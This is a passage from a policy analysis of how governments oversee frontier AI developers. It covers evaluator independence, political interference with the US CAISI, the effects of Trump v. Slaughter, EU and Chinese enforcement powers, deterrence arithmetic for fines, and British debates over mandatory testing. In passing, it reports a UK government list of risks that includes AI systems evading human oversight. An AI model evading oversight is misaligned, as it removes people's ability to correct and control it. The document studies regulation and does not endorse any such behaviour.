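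Direct payment is quicker to arrange, and Stein and colleagues regard auditors chosen by companies as a more flexible supply than public bodies. That is a fair argument for using direct payment in low-stakes work. Some changes can also reduce the developer's control over the money. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a "skilled person" review of a financial firm and choose the reviewer itself, while the firm pays. Meta funded the Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on its platforms, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million for six years. Meta can't take that money back, but the board still relies on the company for further funding.

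None of these designs stops a developer from withholding access. An evaluator with guaranteed pay can still spend three weeks waiting for logs, so independent funding helps most where the law also guarantees access.

### People who have worked for developers

Critics of strict separation argue that most people who understand frontier models learned about them at a developer. The British institute was strong early on partly because it hired such people. The banking evidence also supports the critics, because less experienced supervisors were more lenient. An oversight body that excluded everyone with industry experience might trust companies more, because its staff couldn't tell when a company's explanation was wrong.

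Recusal, which keeps people off cases where they have a conflict, preserves much more expertise than excluding everyone who has worked for a developer. An office might have 40 technical staff, 20 of whom used to work for one of five developers, with four from each. Excluding all 20 would leave 20 people for every review. Barring them only from reviewing their former employer would leave 36. Recusal works less well if 12 of the 20 came from the same company, or if the four who must stand aside are the only biologists.

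Share ownership needs a stricter rule than past employment, because an evaluator's finding can raise or lower the value of the shares. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a proposal to bar people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it. In this field the rule should extend to options and any right to future shares, since former employees may hold both. Kalkar and colleagues also want to stop evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate. A consulting contract could be worth more than the evaluation, and the evaluator might later have to judge its own advice.

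Disclosure takes little effort and lets outsiders spot patterns, such as an office that hires mostly from one developer. But it doesn't remove the conflict. A reader who learns that an evaluator used to work at OpenAI can't tell how much that may have biased the report, or in which direction. Disclosure is most useful for enforcing the other rules, because nobody can demand a recusal without knowing about the conflict.

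Cooling-off periods temporarily limit what people can do after leaving a developer or the office that oversees it. A rule on arrival might stop a former employee from working on the old employer's models for two years. This recusal can be temporary because knowledge of a company's current models goes out of date quickly. A rule on departure might stop an official from joining a developer for a year. That would reduce officials' temptation to please a future employer, but it could also put off people who don't want a career in government. The office could pay leavers while they wait. If ten people left each year on salaries of $200,000, this would cost $2 million a year, a fifth of the American centre's annual budget.

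The case for making departing officials wait a long time before joining a developer is weaker than the case for changing who pays auditors. Agarwal and colleagues looked for harm from examiners' later careers and found none, whereas the Gujarat trial found a large effect from a package of changes that included who paid the auditors. A shorter ban, covering only developers whose models the official had recently reviewed, would deal with the clearest conflict of interest and leave other jobs open. Officials should also have to withdraw from a company's cases as soon as they begin discussing a job there.

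Rotation moves evaluators on before they become too close to a company. The evidence that it works on its own is poor. Gujarat's three-year limit did not keep its auditors honest, because a reputation for leniency also helped them win the next client. In banking, when supervisors switched from examining state banks jointly to taking turns, those banks received better ratings than similar banks whose supervision had not changed. The stricter supervisor had less influence once it alternated with a softer one.

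Rotation also loses knowledge that reviewers have built up about a company. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and reviewers would surely need time to learn a frontier developer's internal systems. An office could replace a third of each review team every year, so that nobody stayed with one company for more than three years and most of the team always knew the company's systems.

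## Independence from the government of the day

Keeping reviewers independent of companies achieves little if a minister can tell them to stop a review. A government may want an AI oversight body to be lenient with a leading developer because the developer brings investment and military advantage, or harsh with a company the government dislikes. Political independence therefore protects developers as well as the public. It has five parts, which a law can grant or withhold separately.

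| Part of independence | What it protects against |
|---|---|
| Appointment and removal: the head serves a fixed term, and politicians need a good reason to end it early | A government replacing the head after an unwelcome finding |
| Budget: funding lasts several years or comes from a levy | A government punishing the body without openly overruling it |
| Publication: the body can release findings without permission | A government hiding a danger, so that nobody asks why it did nothing |
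| Opening a case: staff choose what to investigate | A government steering inspectors away from a friendly company or towards a critic |
| Separation from promotion: another office has the job of helping the industry grow | Officials playing down a danger because their own department wants the industry to succeed |

A head with a ten-year term can do little if ministers are free to halve the budget. Freedom to publish probably deserves priority, because it helps outsiders notice when a government interferes with the other four.

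### The American centre since 2025

The independence of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has little legal protection. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into CAISI, which would be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government (NIST, 2025). Lutnick wanted a place that could check whether a model was safe, but said "we're not going to regulate it", as ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported.

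The loss of two directors within about three months mattered more than the second renaming, which looks like a change of vocabulary. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence".

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre, and dropped him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an official said only that the department had decided to go a different way. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a Washington Post report that Burns lost the job after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. A past job at a developer is a conflict of interest,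 though recusal could have dealt with much of it. Rejecting someone because the White House dislikes a company would be political interference. Without a detailed public explanation, outsiders can't tell whether Burns was dropped over a conflict of interest or over dislike of Anthropic.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had taken office three weeks earlier, became acting head as well. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still unfilled on 8 November, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

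The centre also stopped publishing reports on its model reviews. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect. Secrecy is easier to defend for detailed results about hacking than for a general summary or a finding that a model passed.

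The halt may not have covered everything, since NIST lists an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 published a week after the reported instruction. One example can't establish a pattern, but a centre that published only on foreign models would give the public a misleading picture. The centre would have a motive to do this, because NIST makes it responsible both for evaluating American models and for guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. A report that an American model was dangerous could give a foreign regulator grounds to restrict it.

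Control of the centre has moved towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, described a plan in October to move three senior CAISSI officials there. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An informal arrangement is hard to challenge because legislators may have no written order to ask about.

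These accounts of the halt and the new reporting lines come from unnamed officials. Critics quoted in the Associated Press report fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry, but the report gives no example of an altered finding. There is stronger evidence of high turnover and of silence, which would make any alteration harder to detect.

### The case for being close to the president

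According to ABC News, some people think the move could help the centre because working closer to Trump could give it more prominence and perhaps more money, which such a small centre could use. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department prompted the move.

The argument about prominence has some force, because CAISSI's warnings matter only if somebody powerful acts on them. A president's adviser who hears about a dangerous model in the morning can call the company that afternoon. But prominence that depends on one president's interest can disappear quickly. The argument about money is weaker, because Congress sets the budget and can raise it wherever the staff work.

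The centre could get most of these benefits without giving up publication. It could brief the White House first and publish a summary 30 days later, unless a named official gave written reasons for withholding it. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked for something similar in a letter to Kratsios and Cairncross dated 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported cooperation between the centre and the National Security Agency, and asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible".

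### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves of legal protection

Congress could try to protect the centre by making it an independent agency, but three days after Budd's letter, the U.S. Supreme Court made that much harder in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the law let a president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 ruling that had upheld the same protection.

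The Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three and overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president, who must therefore be able to remove them. The FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court.

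A federal AI regulator would probably need the same powers, so a president could dismiss its leaders at will. Under current American law, giving an agency more power over developers leaves Congress less able to protect the agency's leaders from dismissal.

The ruling left some room for weaker bodies. The court noted that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may merely help Congress to legislate, and it did not define the limits of executive power. Congress might therefore be able to create a testing body with protected leaders that reported to Congress, and leave enforcement to a separate agency under the president. A president could then ignore a finding but not fire the people who made it. No court has approved such a design for AI, and it would be legally riskier if the testers could force companies to hand over models. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter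 and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the court's view that an agency uses executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties.

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, is the main exception. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court stopped Trump from removing Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, while her case continues. The vote was five to four, according to Ballotpedia. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' protection from removal. Bomboy (2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*) reads it as a narrow ruling that the administration had not let Cook argue her case. Either way, the decision offers an AI regulator little protection, because the court bases the Federal Reserve's special position on its resemblance to the national banks of the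 early republic. In her dissent, Justice Sotomayor asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the rule.

Congress can still make a regulator harder to control. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring Senate approval of nominees, or requiring a minimum number of members present or a supermajority for decisions. These rules are better at preventing rash action than at preventing inaction. If a five-member commission needs four votes to act, a president can block it by dismissing the two opposition members, which would suit a government that wanted the commission to stay silent. A legal duty to publish test results by a fixed date would work better for AI oversight, because a government would then have to break the law to withhold them.

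*Trump v. Slaughter* concerns the federal executive. Voters in California and New York elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so the official who can sue a developer under those states' AI laws already has some political independence.

### Brussels and London

The EU AI Office has far more authority than CAISI, but it isn't an independent agency either. It belongs to the European Commission's department for digital policy, which also encourages European companies to build and use AI. Its head is a Commission official and doesn't have the protected term that FTC commissioners had.

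The office's main protection is that no single national leader controls the Commission. The EU's treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments. An alert from the independent scientific panel also makes it harder for managers to say they didn't know about a dangerous model. But commissioners are politicians with other priorities. The Commission negotiates the EU's trade agreements, so it could be tempted to soften a case against an American developer to help a trade deal. Moving the office's powers to a separate agency would raise legal difficulties, because EU case law going back to the *Meroni* judgment of 1958 limits how much discretion such agencies can have.

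Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is also responsible for helping the British AI industry grow. Ministers can change the institute's work without asking Parliament. In February 2025 they replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The institute's formal position is therefore much like CAISSI's, but the institute has kept publishing, including its findings on developers' safeguards. Much of the difference between the two in 2026 comes from their governments' choices, and a future British minister could choose differently. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading "a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder. If Parliament passes an AI law, a right to publish would be a small addition to it.

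### A nuclear regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power

All three governments house AI testing alongside people whose job is to help the industry. Japan did the same with nuclear regulation before March 2011, when a tsunami knocked out power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant and three reactors melted down. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear energy. Officials moved between regulating nuclear energy and promoting it during their careers.

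An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that the Fukushima nuclear accident was "manmade". It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The commission found that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. The nuclear safety agency knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this, but gave it no specific instructions to do so. The agency had also failed to pass on American emergency measures that, in the commission's view, might have prevented the accident.

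The commission did not isolate the effect of putting the regulator in that ministry. It also found that the regulators lacked expertise and that TEPCO had influenced them directly, so a separate agency with the same staff might have deferred to the company too. Still, the ministry's position gave officials a reason not to press TEPCO, since an order to strengthen one plant would have raised awkward questions about the others.

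Japan replaced the agency in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the environment ministry. The prime minister appoints its five members for five-year terms with parliament's consent, and can remove them only on limited grounds. The reform also tried to change officials' career incentives through a "no-return rule", which restricts the authority's staff from moving back to offices that promote nuclear power.

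The new authority has shown that it can refuse to let a reactor restart. In November 2024 it rejected a restart at Tsuruga because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. Its independence has also contributed to delays, along with stricter standards, court cases and local opposition. Japan had 54 commercial reactors before the accident, and only 14 had restarted by the end of 2024. Supporters of lighter AI oversight can fairly ask who would be responsible for a similar delay to useful technology.

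### Should unelected experts decide?

The democratic objection to independent oversight is that voters can't remove experts with secure posts who choose badly how much risk a country should accept. Frontier AI could affect jobs, schools, medicine and war. A virologist can say whether a model helps people make a pathogen, but has no special standing to decide how much risk is acceptable in return for faster medical research.

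Roberts makes the constitutional version of this argument in *Trump v. Slaughter*. He writes that when officials who answer to a president use power badly, the people "know whom to blame—and whom to fire". He adds that agencies independent of the president are still subject to politics, because Congress gains influence over them instead. He supports this point by quoting a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, then a law professor and now a justice, who joined the dissent in *Slaughter*.

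The objection applies much more strongly to letting experts choose the acceptable level of risk than to letting them report what they found. An elected government may decide to allow a dangerous model because it values the benefits more, but voters can judge that decision only if they know about the danger. According to Roberts's theory, presidential control should make responsibility clear. CAISSI fits this poorly, because the public learned of the halt in publication from unnamed sources in a newspaper and can't see the findings that the centre held back.

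Defenders of independent bodies usually offer several ways to keep them accountable.

A body that publishes the reasons for its decisions lets other experts find mistakes and lets voters see its value judgements, such as its choice of a threshold. If trade secrets or security prevent it from publishing everything, a legislative committee can see the full reasons, but the public then has to trust the committee.

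In hearings, legislators can question the head of an oversight body and defend it from the rest of the government. But their requests are easy to ignore unless a majority is willing to issue a subpoena or withhold money. Members of Congress asked why CAISSI's reports had stopped, including in a polite letter from Budd, a member of the president's own party, yet by November the centre was still not publishing its research. Legislators from places that depend on a developer may also press for leniency.

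Courts can check whether an oversight body stayed within its powers and followed fair procedures, but they are less able to judge whether a test elicited everything a model could do. They also tend to catch excessive regulation more reliably than weak regulation, because a developer facing a costly order has good reason to sue, whereas members of the public who might suffer from a lenient decision may not know about it or have the right to challenge it.

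A legislature can give an oversight body a fixed mandate, deciding which dangers matter and leaving the experts to judge whether a model presents them. Central banks are the usual precedent, but a central bank with a 2% inflation target can compare its results with a published figure every month, and AI oversight has no comparable measure of safety. A law could limit the body to a few severe dangers, such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks, and expire after five years unless the legislature renewed it. The limit would leave questions about jobs and schools to elected politicians, but each renewal would give developers a chance to weaken the law.

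Letting the government openly override the experts would answer more of the objection. Britain's Treasury can direct the Bank of England on monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances, but it must put the order before Parliament. An AI law could likewise let a minister overrule the experts on a particular release, provided the minister published the decision and took responsibility for it. The government would keep the final say over acceptable risk, and the experts' finding would stay on the record.

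## Powers to order changes, stop a release and punish

Most of the bodies that oversee frontier AI can ask questions and some can fine a developer, but few could delay a launch or withdraw a model. A minister can overrule a decision to block a release only where someone has the power to make that decision.

### From a question to an emergency halt

A regulator's powers can be ranked roughly by how much harm each would do if the regulator were wrong. A fine sounds severe but ranks low, because a court can return the money, whereas nobody can give a developer back a month's lead it lost to a competitor. The table gives a suggested standard for each power.

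| Power | Evidence the regulator should need | Developer's appeal | Cost of a mistaken order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question or demand for documents | A stated purpose, but no suspicion of a breach | Ask for a narrower demand, then go to court | Staff time and some exposure of secrets |
| Fine | Proof that the developer broke a rule | Full court review, with payment on hold | Money and reputation |
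| Required change | Tests or documents that link a specific weakness to a specific harm | Offer another remedy, then go to court | Engineering time and perhaps a worse product |
| Delayed release | A failed test, or an unanswered question about a severe danger | A ruling within days from somebody outside the review team | Lost sales and a longer wait for users |
| Withdrawal | Strong evidence that lesser changes would leave a severe danger | A hearing beforehand, then a court that can suspend the order | Lost revenue, and failures at businesses that rely on the model |
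| Emergency halt | A credible sign of severe and imminent harm | A hearing within days, and automatic expiry | Sudden failures, with no time for customers to prepare |

An emergency halt should need weaker evidence than a withdrawal because it is short. In rough terms, an order is worth making when

*p* × *e* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the model would otherwise cause the harm, *e* is the share of the harm that the order would prevent, *H* is the size of the harm and *C* is the cost of the order. Suppose a model could do $20 billion of damage, and either a halt or a withdrawal would prevent half of it (the halt by giving engineers time to fix the fault). A two-week halt that costs $200 million is then worth ordering if *p* is above 2%. A withdrawal that costs $4 billion needs a *p* above 40%.

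Officials will rarely know *p* for a new kind of danger, so they can use this to judge how much evidence to demand, but not to make the decision itself. It also shows how a regulator could abuse a halt by renewing a two-week order ten times, which amounts to a withdrawal on thin evidence. Each renewal should therefore require more proof than the last.

Appeals need different rules depending on which power the regulator has used. If an appeal automatically suspended an emergency halt, any developer could lift the halt by filing one. Suspending a fine during an appeal does little harm, since the regulator can collect the money later.

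### What the European Commission can order

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission most of these powers over general-purpose models. Its demands for documents and its own tests come first. Article 93 then lets it request that a developer:

- comply with the act's basic duties, such as those on documentation and copyright
- reduce a systemic risk, if an official evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it
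- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it

The word "request" is misleading, because the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply. Oddly, the Commission needs a worrying evaluation before it can require risk reduction, but under the act a withdrawal only has to be "necessary and appropriate". EU law's general principle of proportionality should make up for much of this difference, since a court would ask whether a milder measure would have worked.

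A case that goes all the way would run roughly as follows.

1. The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.
2. Otherwise the developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission requests a measure. The Commission can skip this wait if the matter is urgent.
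3. If the developer doesn't comply, the Commission sends its preliminary findings and hears the developer's reply.
4. The Commission can then impose a fine of up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.
5. The developer can go to the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Going to court doesn't suspend a Commission decision unless a judge orders it.

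The Commission can also fine developers for breaking the act's other rules on these models, for giving misleading information and for refusing access to a model. When setting a fine, it must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so fines should usually be below the 3% maximum.

Article 93 has no separate procedure for an emergency halt. The Commission can act faster by skipping the ten days, but a developer that ignored an urgent request would face a fine some months later, and the model could stay online in the meantime. The article is also better suited to a model already on the market than to one awaiting release.

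A company accused of a breach needs to see the case against it, but the file may reveal which employee or customer complained, which can discourage people from giving evidence. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, addressed this problem in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The feedback concerns the Commission's draft procedure for AI systems, which is separate from the procedure for models. The institute broadly supported the rules on access to the file but asked for stronger protection for third parties who supply information.

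### When a fine deters

The EU's powers depend heavily on fines, so it matters whether a fine of this size would change a developer's behaviour. The standard way to think about this comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about money will obey a rule when

*d* × *F* > *G*

where *d* is the chance of detection, *F* is the fine and *G* is what the company gains by breaking the rule.

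For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, and New York's RAISE Act has the same limit for a first violation.

| Chance of detection | Expected fine with a $1 million cap | Expected fine at 3% of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $15 million |
| 5% | $50,000 | $75 million |
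| 10% | $100,000 | $150 million |
| 25% | $250,000 | $375 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $750 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $1.5 billion |

Suppose skipping a required test lets the company launch two weeks early and earn an extra $100 million. The 3% fine deters this if the chance of detection exceeds about 6.7%. The $1 million cap doesn't deter it even if detection is certain, because the company would still come out $99 million ahead. The company takes in $1 million roughly every ten and a half minutes. A state could try to count each day or affected user as a separate violation, but the company would contest the count.

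Capping fines at a percentage of turnover has a weakness too, because some developers have a powerful model but little revenue. With turnover of $100 million, a 3% cap allows a fine of only $3 million. The EU's ceiling is never below €15 million, which helps, but that may still be small compared with what such a company hopes to gain from being first.

Some of the many factors the formula leaves out make a fine a weaker deterrent than it appears. A company may not have to pay even if its breach is detected, because the Commission may fail to prove the breach or lose in court. Suppose the Commission has a 40% chance of noticing the breach, a 50% chance of proving it and an 80% chance of winning in court, and that the typical fine is a quarter of the maximum, or $375 million. The expected fine is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 × $375 million, or $60 million, which is no longer enough to deter the early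 launch.

Mistaken fines also weaken deterrence, because a company that might be fined even if it obeys the rule has less to gain by obeying. Suppose the chance of a $1.5 billion fine is 10% for breaking the rule and 4% for keeping it. Breaking the rule then adds 6 percentage points to the chance of a fine, or $90 million in expected fines. That is less than the $100 million gain from breaking the rule, so the company would still break it. Deterrence is therefore a reason to give developers rights of appeal, separate from any concern for the developers themselves.

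A fine can't exceed what a company is able to pay, so it deters poorly when the company is close to bankruptcy or when the possible harm is far larger than its assets. The managers who choose an early launch may also have sold their shares and left before the company is fined.

Other omitted factors have the opposite effect. Many employees care about safety for its own sake, and even a $1 million penalty attracts publicity because it is an official statement of wrongdoing.

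### More inspections, few penalties

The formula suggests that a regulator can compensate for small fines by catching more offenders. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) gives reason to doubt this. It reports a second experiment by Duflo and colleagues in Gujarat, where they also tested new rules for pollution auditors. They worked with the state's environmental regulator to inspect a randomly chosen group of the study's 960 industrial plants about twice as often as usual. The other plants had the normal number of inspections.

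According to a 2014 version of the study, the plants with extra inspections were more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution limits, but no more likely to face a costly penalty. Slightly more of them met the limits, and their average pollution did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

Rare penalties are part of the explanation. As in the audit trial, the regulator kept its expensive sanctions mostly for extreme polluters. Managers of a plant moderately above the limit learned from a second or third visit that they would get another letter. In the formula, *d* doubled but *F* stayed close to zero for most plants, so the product did too.

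Targeting also mattered. The researchers had to assign the extra inspections at random, whereas the regulator normally concentrated on the plants it suspected most. About half of all plants had less than one inspection a year, while those that officials expected to be dirtiest might have ten. Duflo and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate that the inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions, unlike the simple comparison between the two groups.

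AI regulators have few enough developers to watch that they could visit all of them, so choosing which companies to visit matters less than it did in Gujarat. They still have to choose which models, safeguards and internal uses to examine, and the lesson about targeting should hold there. The lesson about penalties seems stronger. If a regulator never goes beyond warnings, hiring more inspectors would probably produce more warnings. The American savings and loan supervisors changed lenders' behaviour by examining them more often, but they took many more enforcement actions at the same time.

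### China's filing regime

China makes companies satisfy officials before they launch certain AI services, whereas fines come after a breach. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, as most general chatbots could, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. This is officially a filing, not a licence, but in practice a company waits for the regulator to accept it. The regulator reported that 302 generative AI services had completed the process by the end of 2024.

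The regime was still in place at the start of 2026, and two changes had given it a firmer formal basis. A national standard on the security of generative AI services took effect in November 2025, replacing a technical document from early 2024. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, mentions AI and calls for stronger safety supervision of it.

China begins at the "delayed release" rung of the ladder. The company has to show that its service is acceptable, so officials don't have to prove that a model is dangerous. A company that is refused has good reason not to sue, because it will need the same agency's approval for its next product. If a company breaks the rules after launch, officials can order corrections and then suspend the service.

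The regime is weaker evidence about frontier safety than its strictness suggests, because the tests mostly concern content. The 2024 technical document listed 31 risks, including challenges to the political system, discrimination and breaches of privacy. It set companies a test of at least 1,000 questions, with a pass mark of 90% acceptable answers. A 10% failure rate may be tolerable for awkward political answers but would be far too high for help with biological weapons. The measures also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so companies can deploy a model internally before any filing.

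A country can require approval before launch and still have a competitive AI industry, as China does. But a deeper review, covering weapons or loss of control, might take longer than China's.

### American bills that stop at different points

Congress has considered several proposals for checking models before release, which differ mainly in what happens after a model does badly. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, proposed one of the milder versions in July 2026. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights and technical details at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. A developer that refused would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. A full year at that minimum would cost $36.5 million, just over a quarter of the roughly $137 million that the imaginary company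 with $50 billion in revenue takes in each day.

The bill would apply to any model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The text published by the Office of Senator Warner (2026) includes models that somebody could modify to reach that level, which sensibly covers dangerous abilities hidden behind safeguards. But the bill would not let the agency stop a release. In *from voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, the law firm King & Spalding explains that the agency's director would share voluntary guidance with companies, and describes the result as "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime".

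Warner also backed a bill with Brian Schatz of Hawaii, another Democrat. It would create an AI safety board under the Commerce Department and make developers share any new model with the federal government before releasing it to the public (Grube 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*). Schatz, Warner and Andy Kim of New Jersey tried to force a Senate vote on it around the end of September. A Republican objection blocked them, but Warner promised to keep trying (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

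Requiring developers to share their models is valuable because the government would no longer have to rely on their consent. The board would gain evidence and some time, but a developer could still launch its model unless the law also let the board block the release. Placing the board in the Commerce Department is another weakness, because the department promotes American industry and its leadership has already kept CAISI, the existing testing centre, short of permanent directors.

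Other senators have gone further. PYMNTS's *Senators to Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Provide Federal Oversight of AI Risks* (2025) describes a proposal by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, for a federal programme that would evaluate AI risks and bar a system from deployment until it met the programme's criteria. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined a duty of care for developers with a power to block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, so developers would get a single set of rules in exchange for a more powerful regulator. States would lose their AI laws even if the federal government never used its power to block models.

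A law must also settle what happens if the tester doesn't finish in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but couldn't block them, and developers could launch once a deadline passed. The institute points out that CAISI's capacity would limit how well this check worked. If eight models arrive and the staff can examine five, three are released unexamined. If no model could launch until its review ended, those three would be delayed because the government hadn't hired enough people. A fair compromise would let most models launch at the deadline but allow an extension, with written reasons, if early tests had found a serious problem.

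### Britain's dispute over acting alone

In the autumn of 2026, Britain debated whether to take any of these powers. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government could not rely solely on developers to assess and manage the risks of their own products. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), he promised to consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, could better protect essential services. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) gave hospitals and utilities as examples of these services, and listed AI systems evading human oversight among the risks. It also quoted Narayan's advice to developers, which he had no legal power to enforce: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system".

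A week later the government tabled an amendment to the bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says it is meant to help the government find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in the critical opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes the new clause as far broader. In Smith's account, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalise those that refused. The law could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model.

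Both descriptions could be accurate, because a clause can grant wide powers that ministers later use narrowly. Smith's complaint about procedure is strong, because the government introduced the clause at the last main stage for amendments, which left Parliament very little time to debate how far the powers should go. But even on Smith's reading, powers to inspect, test and penalise don't clearly include a power to stop a release.

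That power was one of the things a committee of MPs found missing a month later. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identified ten gaps in Britain's framework. Several concern the ladder directly:

- the law sets no thresholds for acceptable risk
- nobody has a statutory right of access to models
- developers don't have to produce evidence of safety before release, or report incidents
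- no official can restrict or halt deployment
- safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse

The power to halt a model depends on an agreed threshold for using it. Without one, an official would have to invent a threshold during the emergency, and the developer would challenge it in court. The committee praised the AI Security Institute but stressed that it isn't a regulator. It warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the public assessment of a model differs from the company's. It wanted a government accountable to Parliament to decide what risk is acceptable.

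The prime minister, Andy Burnham, discussed the subject on 30 November. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript from the committee's chair, he reads from a letter in which the institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this seemed to be speeding up development. On 5 December the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, Blaise Metreweli, called for developers to give independent researchers access before every commercial release, including open-weight releases.

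The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British law on mandatory testing the next day. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he argued that a national law could achieve little when American and Chinese companies do most of the development, and that it might cut off Britain's access to the foreign models it needs for its own defence. The government prefers to seek common safeguards through its presidency of the G20 in 2027, although Burnham has kept open the option of acting before those talks end.

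Reynolds's fear has some basis. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. But the gap between Britain, which has no general AI law, and the EU, which has a demanding one, is only four percentage points, and other laws, such as those on privacy and competition, may explain part of it. The percentages don't show how long the delays lasted or whether the best models were among those delayed or withheld. They suggest that regulation has had a real but modest effect on access so far. A power to halt models could have a larger effect, especially in a market smaller than the EU's, but no figures exist for that.

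The objection is also much stronger against some powers than others. A developer might well skip Britain to avoid a six-month approval process. It is less likely to give up British customers over a duty to report incidents, or over tests similar to those it already allows voluntarily. Britain could therefore start by requiring incident reports and access for testing, and reserve any power to stop a release for a short list of severe dangers.

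The Cyber Bill's focus on essential services offers another way round the problem. Britain can order a British hospital or power company to stop using a model, even if it can't make a company in San Francisco switch the model off. Such an order protects those services from a faulty model, but it may take away a tool that their defenders need, and it doesn't stop an attacker abroad from using the same model against them. Reynolds is right about the danger from attackers abroad, which only cooperation with developers' home governments can address.

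### Orders that can't reach the model

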